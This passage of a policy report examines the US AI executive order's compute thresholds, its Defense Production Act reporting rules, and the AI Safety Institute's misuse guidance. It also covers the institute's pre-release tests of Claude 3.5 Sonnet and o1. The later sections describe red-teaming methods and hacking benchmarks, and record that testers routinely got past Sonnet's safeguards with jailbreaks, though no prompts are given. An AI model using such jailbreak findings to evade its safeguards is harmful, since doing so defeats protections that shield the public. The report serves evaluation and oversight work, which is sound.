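Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A company whose model crossed the order's threshold had to report to the government. If the model was harmless, the company lost some staff time and officials read an unnecessary report. A dangerous model below the threshold was a worse problem, because the government might never hear of it. Hooker's evidence on small models is therefore a stronger objection to the order than her point that large models may be safe.

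In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that the order was motivated by harmful effects but triggered by inputs. They cite the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, which shows that military usefulness does not require enormous training runs. But a lower compute threshold alone would not have brought these models under section 3(k), which is limited to large, general models. Gupta and Reddie want rules based on demonstrated capability, which officials would measure with continually updated benchmarks.

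### The threshold and later models

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated to be over 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order, so no model known to be over the general line came out while the order was in force. The line still had a use, because the order also covered ongoing training, and xAI had very likely begun training Grok-3 before the revocation.

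Epoch AI projected that about 10 notable models would be trained with over 10^26 operations by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 for 2027. Its median projection for the start of 2030 was over 200. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 by the end of 2028 and warned that such growth could strain the officials who monitor these models. These forecasts are the best guide to the number in 2026, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Outsiders often have to infer it from benchmark scores, a method that Epoch AI found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model exceeded 10^26.

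Compute has also become a weaker guide to which model is most capable. Grok 4, released in 2025, had the most pretraining of any model so far, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One suspected reason is that other companies had better training methods.

Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". The student may be almost as capable while using far less compute, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. If the teacher was over the threshold, its developer had to report it, but the order had no explicit rule for the student. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos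 (2025) nevertheless defend thresholds as a simple, if imprecise, way to select models for closer study.

Reasoning at run time is harder to handle. Many newer models work through a problem before answering, and more computing at that stage can improve the answer without adding to training compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that users could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Governments can't just add run-time compute to the total, because it depends on how each user runs the model. Ord also thought the effect had limits, since an older model such as GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times more computing per answer. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI added, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, that when two models use equal computing at run time, the one with more training compute still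 tends to perform better. Training compute can therefore still help officials pick out the models most likely to be dangerous, but a model below the threshold may be dangerous too.

The order also left open what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw data. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the compute, although changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for later training, its model would be below the 10^26 threshold by their method but above it if all training counted.

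### The same number in other laws

California legislators used 10^26 operations as a threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They added a second condition, a training cost of more than $100 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. On Heim and Koessler's estimate, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, so the cost condition was harder to meet than the 10^26 threshold, and it would have become harder as computing got cheaper.

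Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and includes in that total the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold at the time.

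Legislators knew that the number might become outdated. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, warns that models that come from smaller companies or lag behind the most advanced ones may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Yet during the bill's passage, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, according to a later California Assembly analysis. The legal news site JD Supra explains that the state's technology department instead reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes.

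New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the 2025 RAISE bill included a dollar threshold, while SB 53's definition of a large developer did not at that stage.

The European Union's AI Act set a threshold ten times lower than the order's. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level, but estimated that only two of them exceeded 10^26. The Act also requires more of developers than the order did. They must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

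The European compute threshold is also less final. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as training data and number of users. Officials can therefore cover a distilled model that the threshold misses. The US federal order of 2026 went back to defining models by capability, with a classified threshold for cyber abilities.

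## What did AI companies have to report, and on what legal basis?

Companies that were training models above the order's thresholds, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. The legal basis for these requirements was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could get industry to supply what the military needed.

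### The Defense Production Act

Three of the Act's original seven parts, called titles, remain. Title I lets the president make companies fill certain government orders before their other work, as President Trump did with ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains various other powers, including one in section 705 to collect information.

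The order cites the Defense Production Act without naming a section. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues pointed out in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that its demand for "information, reports, or records" resembles the wording of section 705. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress specified that this includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

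Earlier presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries. In 2022, for example, BIS completed a study of communications technology supply chains. The department had last studied the AI industry in 1994.

Anyone who willfully refuses to answer commits a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a training run at the order's threshold, but the prison term and the courts are more serious threats. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. The next section of the Act lets the president ask a court for an injunction against any violation.

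Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing a company's answers if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as someone who refuses to answer.

### What the reports had to cover

The order listed four subjects:

- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process
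- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response
- the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters

The questions about weights are directly relevant to dangerous capabilities because someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, just as users of an open model can. A company that tested a model thoroughly and added good safeguards could still lose control of it if a weak password let someone steal the weights.

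The duty applied "on an ongoing basis", so companies had to report more than once. The duty also gave them a reason to stay just under a threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, especially those that did not want to share sensitive information with the government. In *The AI Executive Order*, the firm compared this to Nvidia's design of a chip that fell just below the limits in American export rules.

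Section 4.2(c) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order based these rules on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks.

### The survey of January 2024

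On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It did not announce the survey in a public rule. The same day, according to Bullock and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model". Taken literally, this went well beyond the order, which covered only models above the thresholds.

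Bloomberg Law reported in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would have to disclose information about future large models. Commerce did not say who received the survey. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues still found almost no public information about the requirements beyond the order itself.

The clearest official account of the results is a single sentence from October 2024, in which the White House announced that companies had notified Commerce of the results of their red-team safety tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The sentence includes no names or numbers. The public does not know which models the companies described, what the tests found, or whether any result alarmed officials. The public also does not know whether anyone in government checked the companies' answers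 or acted on them.

That one sentence in the announcement is puzzling because no known model had yet crossed the order's general threshold. BIS wrote in September that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The companies may have sent results for smaller models, though the order did not clearly require this, or for larger models they had not released.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

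The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and called the January exercise a "pilot survey". The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on 11 September, would have required quarterly reports.

A company planning to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August would have to email BIS by 15 April, because the April notice would cover everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Once it had no more activities to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

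Under this schedule, officials would have had months of warning about a training run, but they might not have learned that a model was dangerous until after its release, because the rule did not require companies to report test results before then. If the company finished its red-teaming in February and released the model on 1 March, its next notice would not be due until 15 April, and its answers to any new questions could arrive in May.

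BIS's questions had to cover the order's three subjects for models and a fourth, which was other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. BIS attributed the fourth to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the Federal Register text of that clause lists only three. BIS could also ask about anything else it considered relevant, since its questions "may not be limited to" these topics. It might therefore have asked about chemical weapons, which the order's interim red-teaming list omitted. Its press release described red-teaming as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the explanation published with the rule repeated the narrower list.

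The proposal also settled some questions that the order had left open. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, so a developer could not exclude later stages from its total number of operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. Its definition of a company could include universities and research centers, and the duty to notify BIS also applied to individuals. It covered foreign developers only if they were in the United States. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

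BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. BIS may have been keeping the companies' answers confidential, or it may not have known the number. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks of one employee's time.

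The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. BIS particularly wanted advice on the quarterly schedule, the technical thresholds, and how to collect and store the information. It described this information as extremely sensitive, and a government file containing the security arrangements of every leading AI company would be a target for spies.

### Was the reporting duty lawful?

The use of the Act drew opposition before the first deadline. In January 2024, the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking it, according to a Politico article excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Bullock and colleagues also list among the legal criticisms a comment that 20 states sent to NIST.

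Mehra (2025) objected in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, that demands for disclosure had no connection to the Act's traditional goals of increasing production, stockpiling or acquiring goods quickly. The Act's history largely supports this description of its goals, since presidents have used it for minerals, an Alaskan pipeline, vaccines and masks. Mehra thought that even Biden's orders on baby formula had stretched the Act too far.

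But section 705 lets the government collect information from companies whether or not it orders anything from them, and Mehra accepted that Biden had "plausibly" derived the disclosure requirements from it. She also described the purpose of the reports by quoting passages about content labels, discrimination and job losses from the order's opening sections. The purpose stated in section 4.2 itself is to ensure the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and critical infrastructure.

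BIS argued that red-teaming results help the government assess industry's ability to support the national defense. It wrote that military aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know whether American companies will supply advanced models and whether those models are reliable and secure. This is a good reason to ask about crashes, errors and theft, but a weaker reason to ask whether a commercial chatbot could help a terrorist grow a virus. To justify asking about such dangers, BIS argued that the government must prepare defense industries for adversaries' use of these models and might need to invest in countermeasures.

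This argument is easier to make because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and, since 2003, the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that helps people attack power grids is plainly relevant to both. BIS nevertheless quoted only the first sentence of the definition in its notice, omitting the second, which mentions protecting infrastructure.

Bullock and colleagues called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious". They wrote that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as shaping plastic or metal. They also cited a 2018 survey of suppliers for the C-17, an Air Force transport plane, in which BIS devoted more than ten pages to physical security and cybersecurity spending. The survey is a stronger precedent for the questions about protecting model weights than for those about red-teaming, which concern what customers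 might do with a product rather than what its supplier spends on security. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published before the order by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also argued that the Act is not limited to military equipment and could have substantial uses in AI.

Other critics objected that there was no emergency. The foundation of the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity called the order "regulatory overreach" and said that the Act was for times of war or national emergency. The statute does not support that limit. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and the Act's statement of policy, which Mehra quotes, also covers defense needs in peacetime. A bill before Congress in 2026 would add an emergency requirement to Title I, allowing presidents to use it only in declared emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act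 of 2026* (2026).

Bullock and colleagues had their own reservations. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark was not legally binding, and in 2003 Congress expressly authorized industry studies. A stronger concern was that the order required continuing reports, which could go on indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had described an industry at a single point in time. Section 705 allows the president to "require such reports" and sets no limit on their number, but a court might have doubted that a permanent reporting system still counted as a study.

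A company could also have argued that the government was unconstitutionally compelling it to speak. Courts generally give officials more freedom to demand factual business information than to make people express opinions. A cluster's location and a test score are facts, and the company would have given them to the government in confidence. Asking a company which of its activities "present concerns to U.S. national security" would have come closer to compelling an opinion.

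The last major objection was that Congress had never voted for AI reporting. In recent years the Supreme Court has looked for clear authorization from Congress before letting an agency decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Mehra expected the courts' renewed interest in the separation of powers to count against the order. But Congress did grant a broad power to collect information, and 5,000 hours of paperwork a year is a small burden for the world's richest technology companies. The objection would have been much stronger if Biden had used the Act to license models. Bullock and colleagues defended the reporting duty but thought that a full licensing system would need new legislation.

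Judging by the statute's text alone, the government had the better case for requiring reports on training plans, computing clusters and security, and a reasonable but less certain case for requiring red-teaming results. No court ruled on the question. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit as of July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later.

### After January 2025

Trump's revocation ended the order's instruction to collect reports before Commerce had finished the permanent rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in a summary based on a mid-November copy. The proposed rule cited both the Act and the order as its authority, and its technical thresholds came largely from the order, so Commerce would have had to revise it before completing it.

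The revocation did not repeal the Act. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then renewed them until 30 September 2026. In October 2026, the Trump administration was still planning to use the Act to increase gas and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. The 2026 bill, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to none, would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000.

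The Defense Production Act also still applied to AI companies. In February 2026, the legal publication Lawfare examined a government threat to use the Act in a dispute over AI safety guardrails. It described the Act's main powers of compulsion as an awkward fit because Congress had designed them for steel mills and tank factories. Section 705 is easier to apply to AI companies because it is used only to obtain information from them. A president could use it to survey them again without reviving Biden's order. The Act's confidentiality rule still protects the companies' answers from 2024, since the rule did not depend on the order.

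## What did the US AI Safety Institute produce under the order?

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The order does not name the institute. Section 4.1(a) assigned tasks to the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, and the department set up the institute inside NIST to do much of the work on dangerous capabilities. By January 2025 the institute had published two drafts of advice for developers and tested two leading models with its British counterpart before their release. It had not published a biology or hacking benchmark of its own.

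### Staff and money

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its plan in a June 2024 slide presentation. The institute would test the most advanced models directly, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security, and would also write guidance and do research. It had offices in San Francisco and Washington and hired from AI companies, universities and government. A consortium of more than 280 outside organizations supported it, with working groups on topics including capability evaluations and red-teaming.

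The institute had little money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 spending law. In July 2024 the federal Technology Modernization Fund began investing $10 million in NIST's work on testing models and safeguards, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. Even if the institute had received both amounts in full, the $20 million total would have been less than a third of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in one training run at the order's threshold.

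A plan to pay outside researchers caused an early dispute. In December 2023, House science committee members from both parties wrote to NIST that they had seen no public process for awarding such grants. They also complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another and did not get enough criticism from outside experts. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had decided nothing. The members had a good point about open competition, since people need to trust a testing body's methods. But an institute this small could hardly have hired every virologist and hacker it needed, so it had to get some expertise from elsewhere.

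### The generative AI profile

Clause 4.1(a)(i)(A) required NIST to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, to generative AI. NIST's AI Innovation Lab coordinated this work, while the institute wrote the separate guidelines on misuse, according to NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024). The generative AI profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is known as AI 600-1 and covers 12 risks. The first it lists is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and others include invented facts, copyright infringement and environmental damage.

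NIST cited recent research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. It agreed with OpenAI that an attacker would also need materials and equipment, and with Sandbrink that biological design tools needed separate attention. It recommended monitoring how well AI systems could help plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and which data and tools those systems could connect to.

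NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and excluded speculative risks from future systems. The CBRN section does not fit this rule well, since it opens with what generative AI may do "in the future" and then reports that the evidence so far shows little effect.

The profile covers cyber risk under "information security", which combines two problems. A model might help attackers find and exploit software flaws, which is a dangerous capability. Attackers might also target the AI system itself, for example to steal its weights or corrupt its training data, and this can happen even if the model is no good at hacking.

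### From threat profile to release decision

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), known as AI 800-1, was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's main document. NIST released it as a draft on 26 July 2024, the deadline for the red-teaming guidelines in clause 4.1(a)(ii). Its guidance is entirely voluntary and covers much more than red-teaming, starting before a model exists and continuing after its release.

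Suppose a company plans to train a model that might be good at hacking. Under the July draft, it would take seven steps:

1. **Anticipate misuse.** The company writes threat profiles, each combining an attacker, a capability and a harmful task. One might describe a small criminal gang that uses the model's skill at finding software flaws to break into a hospital's network. The company estimates the new model's abilities from similar existing models, and judges how much it would help the gang compared with the tools the gang already has.
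2. **Plan.** For each profile, the company decides what level of risk would be unacceptable. It also plans its safeguards and security, and what to do if they are not ready in time.
3. **Prevent theft.** If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the company trains the model only once it has made theft sufficiently unlikely.
4. **Measure.** The company tests the model's capabilities, and a red team tries to get past its safeguards.
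5. **Decide on release.** The company compares the remaining risk with the limit it set in step 2.
6. **Watch for misuse.** After release, it monitors how people use the model, protects outside researchers who act in good faith, and pays rewards for reports of flaws.
7. **Publish.** It regularly reports its test methods, results and safeguards, leaving out details that would themselves be dangerous.

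In the fourth step, the company can start with cheap automated tasks that are easier than the real attack. If the model can't exploit a flaw in a toy program, it probably can't break into a hospital's network. If it succeeds, the company still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous and has to run more realistic and expensive tests. This approach works only if the cheap task is easier than the attack and the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed. The institute therefore recommended giving the model tools and tuning it for the task, as a real attacker might. It also recommended checking that the test questions were not in the model's training data.

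The red team should consist of outside experts whose interests do not conflict with finding problems. It may still have less time or skill than a determined attacker. The company can compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model. The company should account for any remaining gap when it interprets the results.

When deciding whether to release a model, the company should consider leaving a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after the tests end. If the risk is too high, it can modify, delay or cancel the release. Publishing the weights needs particular care, since the company will then have far fewer ways to monitor or respond to misuse.

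Like the order, the draft set no pass mark. Each company would set its own limit, run the tests and judge the result. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that the link between a measured capability and real harm is "often unclear", which makes any fixed limit hard to justify. But without one, two companies could follow every step with equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

### What changed in the second draft

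More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. SIIA, a software industry association, wanted the institute to admit the limits of current measurement and label some practices as aspirational. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested changes including a way to report misuse after release.

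The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025. It added appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also added a practice for reporting incidents, as the Center for Data Innovation had wanted, and advice for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores. The draft stated more prominently that the guidelines concern marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools. The July draft had already recommended comparing a model with existing tools in its first step.

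Some changes made the advice weaker. In July, the institute had recommended that companies identify an unacceptable level of risk and define a threshold for each threat profile, but in January it recommended that they match expected capabilities to suitable safeguards and consider the risk in light of their own "risk tolerances". The step on releasing a model still mentioned modifying or delaying the release but no longer mentioned canceling it, although the step on theft still allowed for halting development. Independence became one of several factors in choosing a red team. The institute also dropped deception and obfuscation from its opening list of misuses, so the guidelines gave even less advice on a danger that the order's testing clauses had already neglected.

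These changes made the guidelines easier for companies to adopt but harder for outsiders to use in judging those companies. Groups with different aims were pleased. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored stricter regulation, also welcomed "important refinements" in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The public had until 15 March to comment, but Trump revoked the order five days after the draft appeared.

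### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The order gave the institute no right to test companies' models, so it needed the companies' consent. On 29 August 2024 NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and reducing risks. The institute would work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

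That autumn the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they shared early findings with each developer before its model was released. They published the results for Sonnet on 19 November and for o1 on 18 December.

### How the two institutes tested Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report testing Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. Their o1 report (2024) covers the same areas except safeguards. For many tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent, meaning software passed the model's commands to a computer and returned the results until the model finished or ran out of steps.

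To test hacking ability, the US institute used Cybench, a public benchmark by Stanford researchers with 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The UK institute used 47 similar challenges, 32 of them private so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Experts rated the difficulty of these challenges using levels such as "technical non-expert", which could describe a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", which means someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

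The table gives the main scores. "Best rival" is the highest score among the comparison models. These were the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the o1 test also included the upgraded Sonnet. Not every model took every test. In the hacking tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
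|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These scores describe models of late 2024, which later ones have far surpassed. Most of the differences between the models were small. The clearest advance was o1's result on Cybench, where it solved 18 of the 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any of the comparison models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. Because there were so few challenges, the standard error on o1's score was 8 percentage points.

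The UK institute also had people help Sonnet with tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. In one task, Sonnet found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints. In another, testers gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. A beginner using the same model would probably have failed at the same steps.

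### What the biology tests measured

The US institute tested the models' biology abilities with five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark about practical research. The questions cover tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences, correcting laboratory procedures and reading tables in scientific papers. PhD-level biologists had also answered the questions, so the institute could compare the models with experts.

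Sonnet scored well below the experts on questions about cloning, laboratory procedures and figures, and about level with them on tables. With software for analyzing sequences, it scored slightly above them on DNA and protein questions. The same software raised o1's score on those questions, but not to the experts' level. On the 33 cloning questions, o1 matched the experts when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Testing a chatbot without tools may therefore understate what an attacker could do with it, because the attacker could obtain similar software.

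In the o1 test, the institute also rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice options had been helping the models. Some of the answers marked wrong were close, such as a DNA length of 380 when the correct answer was 379.

None of these tests measured knowledge of biological weapons. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI say the US tests covered only practical research tasks, not "unequivocally risky activities". They recommended laboratory studies of uplift. The UK institute ran its own biology tests but withheld the findings, so the public learned that the models could help with some ordinary biology, but not whether they could help a terrorist. The US institute remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real-world risk.

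### Safeguards and stated limits

The most worrying result was that Sonnet's safeguards failed against most of the publicly known jailbreaks the US institute tried. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The UK institute routinely got past the safeguards with a mixture of public and private jailbreaks, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* said the safeguard and biology results revealed serious shortcomings and proved the institute's value. NIST was calmer, noting that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems and that companies have other ways to prevent misuse. These readings are compatible, since Sonnet was not unusually weak, but officials could not count on refusals to contain a dangerous capability in any of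 these models.

The institutes warned that their findings were preliminary and did not show whether either model was safe to release. The testers had spent much less than hiring a person to do the tasks would have cost, so a well-funded attacker might get better results from the models. In the first test, they had also tuned their agents particularly for Claude models, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

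The reports show how much the scores depended on the method. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36 percent on the UK's apprentice-level challenges in November and 46 percent in December, when it was a comparison model for o1. On the machine learning tasks, it scored 57 percent in November, but in December, with more attempts and different limits per attempt, no comparison model averaged above 49 percent. The o1 report also contains an error. Its summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 percent, while its detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give 36 percent. The order had called for repeatable and standardized evaluations, and the ten-point change in Sonnet's apprentice-level score in a month suggests that these evaluations were not yet repeatable or standardized.

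### Short tests and voluntary access

Limited time was a more serious constraint for o1 than for Sonnet. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes had to adapt their agents and run the full tests again. The UK institute concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available. On Cybench, Sonnet gained less than one percentage point when the testers doubled its allowance from 50 messages to 100. But o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had mostly stopped improving, so a longer test might well have raised its score.

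The depth of access matters as well as its length. A forum post from June 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, criticized the UK institute's test of the earlier Sonnet, which took place before the August agreements. The UK had shared the results with the US institute. The post argued that the testers had apparently received only shallow access, which it inferred from what Anthropic had left out of its published account, and that users with more time and better techniques might later find abilities the testers had missed. For o1, the institutes received a version that did not have all of its planned safeguards. Such a version refuses less, which helps testers measure capabilities, but testing it cannot show how well the released product resists misuse.

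Another drawback of voluntary access was that a company could decline to take part and could decide how much to publicize the results. OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out the findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also confirms that joint testing took place. The institutes published their own reports, so neither company could keep the results from the public.

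The institute had no power to demand a model, but it still obtained two of the most advanced ones before release, within four months of signing the agreements. US AISI and UK AISI also planned longer tests after release, which would have partly addressed the complaint about time. But a voluntary arrangement is least reliable for alarming models, which officials most need to test, because the companies that have them have the strongest reason to refuse.

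### The TRAINS taskforce

The institute also lacked weapons expertise and the security clearances that often go with it. Its solution was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, created on 20 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired the group, whose first members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency
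- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The members were to share experts and equipment, develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their subjects included nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

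The TRAINS taskforce put into practice the national security memorandum that clause 4.8 of the order had called for. Biden issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024, and unlike the order, it gave tasks to the institute by name. Some cooperation between agencies had already begun with the o1 test, when specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA helped with the hacking evaluations and others from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. TRAINS was two months old when Trump revoked the order, and it continued after the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

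### Benchmarks, or guidance about them?

Clause 4.1(a)(i)(C) required NIST only to launch its benchmark initiative. But on a web page about its duties under the order, NIST wrote that it "will create guidelines and benchmarks" for harmful capabilities, giving cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

A later version of the page, NIST's *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, lists what it had released under this clause and the related ones on red-teaming and testbeds:

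| Release | Date | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI challenge | 29 April 2024 | An evaluation challenge for generative AI |
| ARIA | 28 May 2024 | A program for testing AI's effects on people and society |
| Dioptra | 26 July 2024 | Free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system |
| AI 800-1, first draft | 26 July 2024 | Advice on managing misuse, including how to test for it |

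None of these is a benchmark for dangerous capabilities. Dioptra comes closest to a working test, but it measures how well an AI system withstands attacks rather than whether the system could help someone carry out an attack.

In the joint tests, the US institute relied on public benchmarks built by other researchers, including Cybench and LAB-Bench. It improved them by fixing bugs, adding tools and rewriting questions. In October and November 2024 it also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the British and Singaporean institutes, using existing benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The institutes acknowledged that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal differences between good models. NIST explained that the institutes wanted to practice working together rather than learn anything new about Llama.

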